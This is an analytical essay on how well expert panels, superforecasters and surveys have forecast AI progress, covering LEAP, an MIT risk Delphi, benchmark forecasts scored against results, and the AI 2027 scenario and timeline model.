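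LEAP's panelists write rationales for the organisers, not for one another. Experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of them in the first three waves, and the best win prizes. Panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's only after the institute publishes the results, and by then the next survey is usually about something else. LEAP is therefore a repeated survey rather than a Delphi, even though it has a fixed panel, written reasons and many rounds of questions.

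The reason for dropping discussion is not entirely convincing, because discussion can improve forecasts without producing agreement. A better test would compare participants' forecasts on the questions that have since resolved, before and after the tournament's discussions.

Leaving out discussion keeps the answers more independent, but not completely independent, because the organisers give every panelist the same background information. Murphy and colleagues accept that this may make errors more alike. For example, when panelists forecast the share of American work hours in which people would use generative AI, the survey gave 2 percent as the recent figure. That came from an early version of a study, and a later version implied about 4.1 percent, so every panelist had started from a figure that was probably about half what it should have been. Their median forecast for 2030 was 18 percent.

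LEAP gives more information than most Delphis about how unsure each expert is. Panelists usually give a low, a middle and a high estimate, as some of Dalkey's students did, and put a 50 percent chance on the outcome falling between the low and the high one. For work hours in 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a middle estimate of 9 percent or less and a quarter gave 30 percent or more. The typical expert's own range was almost as wide, from 9 to 28 percent. Over all such questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent of the variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49 percent. If a Delphi brought all the experts to the same middle estimate, the interquartile range of those estimates would be zero, but roughly half of the variation would remain.

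By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28 percent of respondents to the first wave but 14 percent of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories were 8 percent of respondents and 18 percent of those invited, and the AI Impacts surveys also underrepresented them to some extent. Murphy and colleagues weighted their panel's answers to correct for this, and the typical forecast did not change. Weighting cannot show whether the laboratory staff who declined would have answered like those who accepted.

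The number of experts who completed each wave fell by 23 percent from the first to the second and by 4 percent from the second to the third.

### What changed by the eighth wave

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question from wave 1. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Panelists spread their probability over the levels AI might reach by 2040.

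The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent raised their answer by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

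The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, so the two groups converged more in nine months without debate than they had in four months of debate. The comparison is loose, because extinction by 2100 and the general importance of AI by 2040 are very different questions. The most likely cause is that both groups followed the same news about AI. Superforecasters may also have read the institute's published results and seen that the experts expected more. If LEAP had been a Delphi with nine months between rounds, its organisers would probably have attributed the narrowing to feedback. To separate the effect of feedback from other causes, they would need a control group that answered twice without receiving any.

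Wave 8 also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first gave the probability that most LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent and the year 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median answers were 80 percent and 2047.

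2050 is the date with even odds only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057 or 2058. Multiplying one median by another is only approximate, but it shows how much a date can shift when a headline leaves out the condition. The separate questions are still an improvement on the usual Delphi question, because the organisers can see how many panelists doubt that the event will happen at all.

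The panel itself decides whether AGI exists. This rule is clear, but the question is hard to settle because somebody would have to keep a comparable panel together for decades. Members might also raise or lower their standard as AI improves.

Forecasts of what a panel will think can be misread. In the first wave, panelists estimated what share of LEAP's members would judge in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the experts' average for "rapid" was 23 percent. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues had first described it the same way, and the institute later corrected the wording.

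The two numbers can differ a good deal. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and expects 85 percent of members to recognise it if it happens and 5 percent to claim it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 13 percent. A panelist who reports the most likely share would answer 5 percent. Both answers differ from the 10 percent that a reader wants to know.

One question, on software, used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, in the hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the record at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds of it reaching 8 hours by 2030.

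The experts allowed about eight months for the rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours but three or four years for the rise from 3.4 to 8 hours, though each is a little more than one doubling. The superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, which also implies a slowdown, but a milder one. Perhaps panelists had reasons to expect progress to slow after 2026, or perhaps they thought about one question in hours and the other in round years. The AI Impacts respondents similarly seem to have given different answers to two forms of one question. In a Delphi, the organisers could have sent both medians back to the panelists and asked them to explain the difference.

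Panel members might also have learned news from the feedback. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Members who answered after that could have known the result, unlike those who had answered in April.

### The MIT Delphi

The MIT team's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 risks from AI, including fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and systems that pursue goals of their own. The team ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three, a dropout rate of 21 percent. That is low for a long questionnaire, and far lower than the rate in RAND's 1964 automation panel.

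To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The team could track 826 invitations, which led 163 people to complete the survey. Others came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions.

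Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings and all the comments without names, with a summary written by a language model above the comments. On the risk of AI with its own goals, for example, one summary described a split between people who thought such harm unlikely but potentially sudden and catastrophic, and others who thought it implausible with current systems. This feedback is much richer than a median and includes reasons, which helped in Rowe and Wright's experiment. But because everybody read the same summary first, whatever the model left out or put at the top could have influenced the whole panel.

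In later rounds of the MIT study, the questionnaire came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in, so leaving an answer unchanged took the least work. In a classical Delphi, experts could avoid writing a justification by moving towards the median. Agreement in the MIT study is therefore less likely to come from experts avoiding that work, but some who had changed their minds may not have bothered to change their ratings.

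Saeri and colleagues report the panel's ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed from the start or came to agree. Someone could work this out from the team's public data. The published examples of feedback on how severe each harm would be come only from the third round, which suggests that experts may have had just one chance to revise those answers.

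For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10 percent.

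Experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, and who was responsible for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. In the main text, a rating counts as a consensus if at least 90 percent of answers fall within one point of the median and more than 60 percent are exactly on it. In the supplement, the second threshold is 50 percent. Ratings of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus 81 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for ratings of "moderately vulnerable".

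Part of this difference comes from the rule. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the experts must have answered 5, so the second condition is almost met automatically. If the median is 3, answers can spread in both directions, and far fewer may be exactly 3. The first condition is harder to meet at the top of the scale, where it allows only two answers, than in the middle, where it allows three. Experts may well agree more about extreme cases, but the gap between 81 and 14 percent overstates how much more.

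The written comments exposed one bad question. The 24 risks included harm to AI systems themselves, in case such systems can suffer, but the scale of harms covered only people and their institutions. The comments showed that experts had read the question in different ways, and Saeri and colleagues left the ratings for this risk out of their main charts. If the survey had not asked for reasons, it would have produced a low average without revealing the problem.

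### Why risk ratings are not timelines

None of the MIT results gives a date for an AI capability. A 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 combines the chance that AI will be able to do something dangerous, the chance that somebody will use it or lose control of it, and the chance that defences will fail. Two experts could agree on the capability and differ by a factor of ten on the rest. They could also reach the same figure for different reasons, if one expects powerful AI and good defences and the other expects weaker AI and poor defences.

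The scale adds to the difficulty because it classes both a financial loss of $100 billion and the death of a million people as catastrophic, so one expert may have thought of cybercrime and another of a pandemic. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

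The forecasts will be hard to score even in 2030. Each one depends on a scenario, and the description of "pragmatic" measures was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. If governments do something in between the two scenarios, neither set of forecasts will apply exactly. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states in a headline that 18 of the 24 areas "carry" at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe, though the sentence below it attributes the judgment to experts.

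The experts' comments did contain forecasts of capability. One wrote that by 2030 the best models might complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. LEAP's median expert expected only 8 hours by then, at an 80 percent success rate. The MIT team had not asked about this, so there is no way to know how many other experts agreed or whether the comment changed anyone's rating.

None of the four projects used Delphi rounds to forecast when AI will reach a given capability. LEAP comes closest to having what such a study needs, with a stable panel, precise questions and written reasons. Murphy and colleagues are looking for ways to publish some of the rationales behind the highest and lowest forecasts. If the institute showed them to a random half of the panel and then asked everybody the same question again, it could measure how feedback affects AI timelines. For questions that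 resolve within a few years, it could also measure whether feedback made the forecasts more accurate.

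## AI capability forecasts checked against results

Nobody has tested how feedback affects AI timeline forecasts, but forecasters have made enough short-range predictions about AI to compare with what happened. Most of these predictions concern benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to test their models.

### Too slow on benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a prediction platform. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7 percent by mid-2022. The actual score was 50.3 percent, which they had considered very unlikely.

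Steinhardt then entered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6 percent fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more. The result on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, fell at his 66th percentile, so he had expected slightly less. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anybody can make predictions, did a little better than his. The MATH result fell inside the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, but they missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimates that combining two models already published at the time would have scored 74.2 percent.

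Part of Hypermind's error may have come from its website. One participant recalled that the year before, the site had limited how wide a range people could enter, and that it displayed the current scores, which may have kept uninformed forecasters' answers low.

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast AI results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Another question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probability that each group of forecasters gave to the actual results.

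| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But improvements in language models explain all four, so the results are far from independent and the true ratio is much smaller.

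The AI experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters because they expected faster progress, rather than because they knew more about AI. The institute also scored forecasts of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the climate experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the climate experts. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate.

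Over all 38 resolved questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of the educated public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. A one-time survey would get that benefit too, since calculating a median takes no discussion.

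### First forecasts and final forecasts

The institute's summary compares the groups with each other but does not compare their forecasts before and after discussion. Steinhardt's account allows a rough comparison for MATH. In the first stage, with a median date in July 2022, the superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance to a 2024 score above 55 percent. By the final stage, in October 2022, they had raised their forecasts a good deal. A model passed 55 percent by June 2023.

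Revision therefore improved the forecasts on this question, but we can't credit the discussion for all of the improvement. Google's Minerva model had raised the record on MATH from 7 to 50 percent in the summer of 2022, around the time of the first forecasts. The superforecasters had not taken this into account, perhaps because they ran out of time. Anyone who read the news and answered again alone would have made much the same correction.

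Some rationales contained useful information. One participant cited Steinhardt's first contest, in which the score had been four times the forecast, and took it as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The other participants could read this and revise their forecasts, but nobody can measure the effect without a control group.

Even a good discussion might have left out the most important fact, GPT-4's result on MMLU. A participant in both contests later wrote that he had withdrawn from the MMLU question because he had known that result many months before the public. Commenters on Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether people with inside knowledge should take part, but anyone who has signed a confidentiality agreement has a strong reason not to. Anonymity wouldn't solve this, because an unsigned rationale can still reveal a secret.

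### How often the ranges held

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI, asked its readers to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the answers of 421 people, most of whom came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

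Many forecasters gave an 80 percent range as well as a single figure. If they judge their own uncertainty well, about four in five of these ranges should contain the outcome.

| Question | Value when they answered | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
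| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

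On the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of the forecast ranges contained the actual result, almost exactly the share we would want. But the nearly 700 ranges cover only five outcomes, so hundreds might have missed together if one company had released a much better model in December. Fewer than two in five respondents gave a valid range, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

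The FrontierMath median was close to the actual result because two opposite errors offset each other. While people were answering, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the score from 2 percent to about 24. Those who answered earlier were typically about 30 percent too low, and those who answered later about 10 percent too high. In a Delphi, the second round would have started after the news, and every panelist could have overreacted to it. The final median might then have been less accurate than the median of the early and late answers combined.

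Respondents' reasons also varied in quality. On Cybench, where they underestimated scores most, Epoch AI noticed that some had argued from how hard the test looked instead of extrapolating from past scores. On RE-Bench, some forecast scores above about 1.82, the highest the tasks allow. A first round with written reasons would probably have exposed this mistake, and feedback is well suited to correcting it because a panelist who has calculated the maximum can tell the others.

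The resolution rules also affected several scores. About six weeks after the deadline in Steinhardt's second contest, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3 percent on MATH, but it would not have counted because he had ruled out calculators. On FrontierMath, o3 scored about 24 percent in OpenAI's own tests and less than 19 percent in Epoch AI's. A panelist who misreads such rules can be wrong by more than a year's progress.

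### Forecasts that dated within months

The first LEAP forecasts to resolve also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In its fourth wave, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 percent, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

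However, one reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 14 percent is about two of them and 33 percent is five. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had solved one each, though not all the same one, and three in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, far more than any single predecessor but only two more than all of them combined. One lucky answer raises a score by nearly seven percentage points.

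FrontierMath has several hundred problems, so luck affects scores less. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most other members, forecast a top score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best model scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On METR's measure of task length, most forecasters had expected models to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, and one did so in April.

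Todd blames part of his error on adding points when he should have multiplied. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, but someone who expects steady point gains will expect the second step to take much longer.

The Remote Labor Index is an extreme example. It measures the share of real freelance projects, all previously paid for by clients, in which an AI agent's work is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score had doubled roughly every three months. A panelist who made the bold forecast in October 2025 that it would double every year would have predicted about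 5 percent, an eighth of the actual result.

Progress this fast is a particular problem for Delphi studies because their rounds take months. MIT's three rounds ran from September to November, and RAND's panelists in 1964 waited about two months for each new questionnaire. At the Remote Labor Index's average pace, the score would about double during a three-month study, so the figure panelists saw in the first round would be out of date before the report was written. Progress is also uneven. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent, so the timing of one release could double the result used to score a forecast.

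The longest-range forecasts overtaken so far were about open problems in mathematics. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The panel in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. In September 2026, according to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

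LEAP's forecast holds up better than the earlier one. Events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, so a solution in 2026 wouldn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. The earlier forecast's median of 2054 is harder to defend, but its error also shows how little information a median gives about the early years. An expert could have put even odds on a solution by 2054 and still have thought one in 2026 quite possible.

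The Olympiad question and LEAP's forecasts for 2030 can already be scored only because AI reached those milestones early. Counting only such cases biases the results toward forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Benchmark forecasts with fixed dates don't have this bias, because they can be scored on the set date whatever the result. Most of those also underestimated progress, so the bias can explain only part of the pattern.

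### Dangerous capabilities

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how risky its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent to every question. Three questions are a small sample, but the error again came from expecting too little.

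The answers to these questions depend on a company's decisions as well as on AI capability. Respondents suspected that OpenAI would rather not report an increase. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Epoch AI thinks the main error on weapons was misjudging what the models could do. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat. They may be right, but OpenAI's definition also counted meaningful help to people with only basic training, which they had not expected.

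Experts also underestimated AI progress. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and biology specialists forecast when AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, before the study came out. According to Epoch AI, both groups drastically underestimated how much help language models could give.

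This error differs from a bad prediction because the panelists didn't know what existing models could already do. Giving the models the test would have shown this, cost less than another round of questions, and changed more minds. The organisers of any panel on AI should test current models first and include the results with the questionnaire.

### Money, use and public concern

Forecasts of how people would use and react to AI did not all err in the same direction. The AI Digest's respondents expected the three companies' yearly revenue rate to reach $16 billion, but it reached almost twice that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may prove too high.

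An incorrect starting figure explains part of the error on 2025 revenue. The survey gave a starting total of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from the previous August, but the correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

A wrong starting figure can also hide an overestimate of growth. According to Todd, most forecasters expected 4 percent of work tasks to involve AI by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. But LEAP's questionnaire had given panelists a starting figure of 2 percent, when the recent figure was really about 4.1 percent. If Todd's figures come from the same measure, as they seem to, the panel underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, expecting use to double when it grew by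 about 40 percent.

Forecasters most clearly overestimated public concern. The median respondent to the AI Digest's survey predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. Epoch AI suspects that respondents chose a small round number without much thought. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has not. They deserve some credit, although predicting little change is often safe over a year or two.

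Epoch AI says that forecasters had less data to extrapolate from for these questions than for benchmarks, which seems right. They had a few years of revenue figures and one poll, whereas popular benchmarks produce new results often. Elton made a similar complaint about broadband in 1991. The broadband panels overestimated early use and underestimated later use, but we can't tell from two years of AI revenue whether forecasts of AI adoption will do the same.

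### Would a trend line have done better?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

This result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. On MATH, assuming no change would have failed badly. A trend line drawn before Minerva would have done little better, since the record was about 7 percent before it jumped to 50 percent.

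A trend forecast also depends on how far back the data goes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times for METR's measure of task length of about 210 days in the long-run data, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over 18 months, task length grows about sixfold at the long-run rate and about seventeenfold at the 2025 rate. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster rate would last, and he often put his forecast halfway between the slower and faster trends. This was a reasonable compromise, but it predicted slower progress than occurred.

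Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments that AI would complete eight-hour tasks at a 50 percent success rate by August 2025. Progress that year was faster than the historical rate but fell far short of that. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a mid-January prediction about task length already looked too cautious by early March. Another prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, also seemed to have failed, but the forecaster found on a closer look that the outcome was less clear.

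The tournament's forecasters seem to have underestimated how fast spending on AI training would grow. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year and the experts expected 6 to 20 percent, while Epoch AI estimated 34 to 91 percent. Over six years, the superforecasters' range multiplies spending by less than two, and Epoch AI's by roughly six to 49. Epoch AI's figures are themselves estimates, but forecasters who thought spending would nearly stop growing had good reason to expect low benchmark scores too, and could have corrected both forecasts by looking at a chart of the spending trend.

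Metaculus members can change their forecasts at any time instead of waiting for rounds. On the AI Digest's FrontierMath question, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows a latest estimate of 42.4 percent from only 22 forecasters. The survey's estimate was 40 percent, and both were very close to the outcome of 40.7 percent. The comparison favors Metaculus if its members were still updating late in the year, when most of the year's results were already known.

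A longer record comes from 111 questions about AI progress that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned on Metaculus in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. It also cites a 2021 check of 64 questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress. The tendency to underestimate progress may therefore be recent. A panel that shifted its forecasts by a fixed amount towards faster progress would have made them worse in 2021, and could do so again if progress slowed.

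### A scenario and a model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story of how AI might develop that includes figures for many measures. Forecasters can use these figures to calculate how fast events are moving relative to the story. For example, in the story a leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the story's speed.

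In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) combined such measures and estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent, which they considered a worse guide. The SWE-bench Verified score was far behind the scenario, at 74.5 percent in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85 percent, while revenue was slightly ahead. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed and considered public concern about AI the scenario's biggest error.

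A scenario that many people thought was wildly fast was too fast, but it was closer to the results than most of the panels' forecasts. Unlike a median year, it also provided a series of dated figures that anyone can check every few months.

The project also runs a mathematical model, and in August its forecasters used three ways to date an "automated coder". This is an AI so good that a company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest way starts from uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. The forecasters assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady interval, so the time left is

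*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

where *u* is the uplift now, *U* the uplift of an automated coder and *d* the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 now, 20 at the milestone, and five months for each doubling. That makes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.2, the highest figure in a METR study that probably understated it, the wait would be about 33 months. If the doubling time was 3.5 months, as staff surveys at Anthropic suggested, it would be 15.

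The other two methods, based on task lengths and on revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. In a Delphi this agreement would be called convergence, and the same warning applies here. The methods used different data, but one person had guessed the numbers used in all of them, and none allowed for what came next.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and that AI itself had caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their own model had put the chance of this by November 2026 at under 4 percent.

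In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then in November, the whole group expected an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027. Even Kokotajlo had previously given that only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

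To get new dates, they ran the model with many sets of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November 2026. In half of these, the AI researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. Simple extensions of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

This way of revising a forecast is more open than a panelist changing 2040 to 2036, because outsiders can see which assumption caused the change. But the February date comes from the few runs that remained after a forecast failed, and any other errors in the model affect it too. Most of the evidence was also a single estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, the model would have been roughly right and the large revision a mistake.

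The August and November dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can. If governments or the companies decide to slow down, the forecast will not be scored, and AI arriving after these dates will not show that the model was wrong. Gordon and Helmer's weapons panel faced the same difficulty with crash programmes.

### What a near-term score says about 2050

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Organisers would learn which kinds of forecaster do best and give more weight to those forecasters' views on distant events. The idea is sensible, and Cooke's method does something similar with test questions, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions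 and their estimates of long-term risk.

That result concerned risks, which depend on much more than capability. The AI Digest's survey tests timelines more directly. People who expected machines to do every task by 2030 forecast its AI research benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected this later, but the difference was well within chance. The 2025 scores therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

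Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI mentions Eli Lifland, who in early 2025 expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who argued that it was several decades away. Erdil could hold that view even if he expected models to pass every test, because they might still be unable to do most jobs. RE-Bench, for instance, has well-defined problems with quick feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks running at once.

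Using the known errors to correct the distant dates gives different results depending on which error is used. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take more than five years to reach 97 percent, and they reached 94 percent in little more than one, about five times faster. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it came this century. Dividing those 24 years by five gives about 2031. On LiveCodeBench, five years of forecast progress took a few weeks, and the same correction gives 2026.

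The correction works only if both forecasts are too slow for the same reason. Forecasters probably underestimated benchmark progress because they started from old scores, measured progress in points and gave too little weight to the faster trend. If they forecast AGI the same way, their date is probably too late. But LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever one proves hardest. Companies can train models intensively on problems with checkable answers, but many occupations offer few of these. A forecaster who was far too pessimistic about FrontierMath may therefore still be right about how long the hardest occupation will take.

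Some questions with intermediate deadlines will help. The tournament's participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does, both groups will have been badly wrong about something much closer to what people want to know than a score on MATH. If he doesn't, the result will hardly distinguish between the groups, because their Brier scores on the question will differ by less than 0.01.
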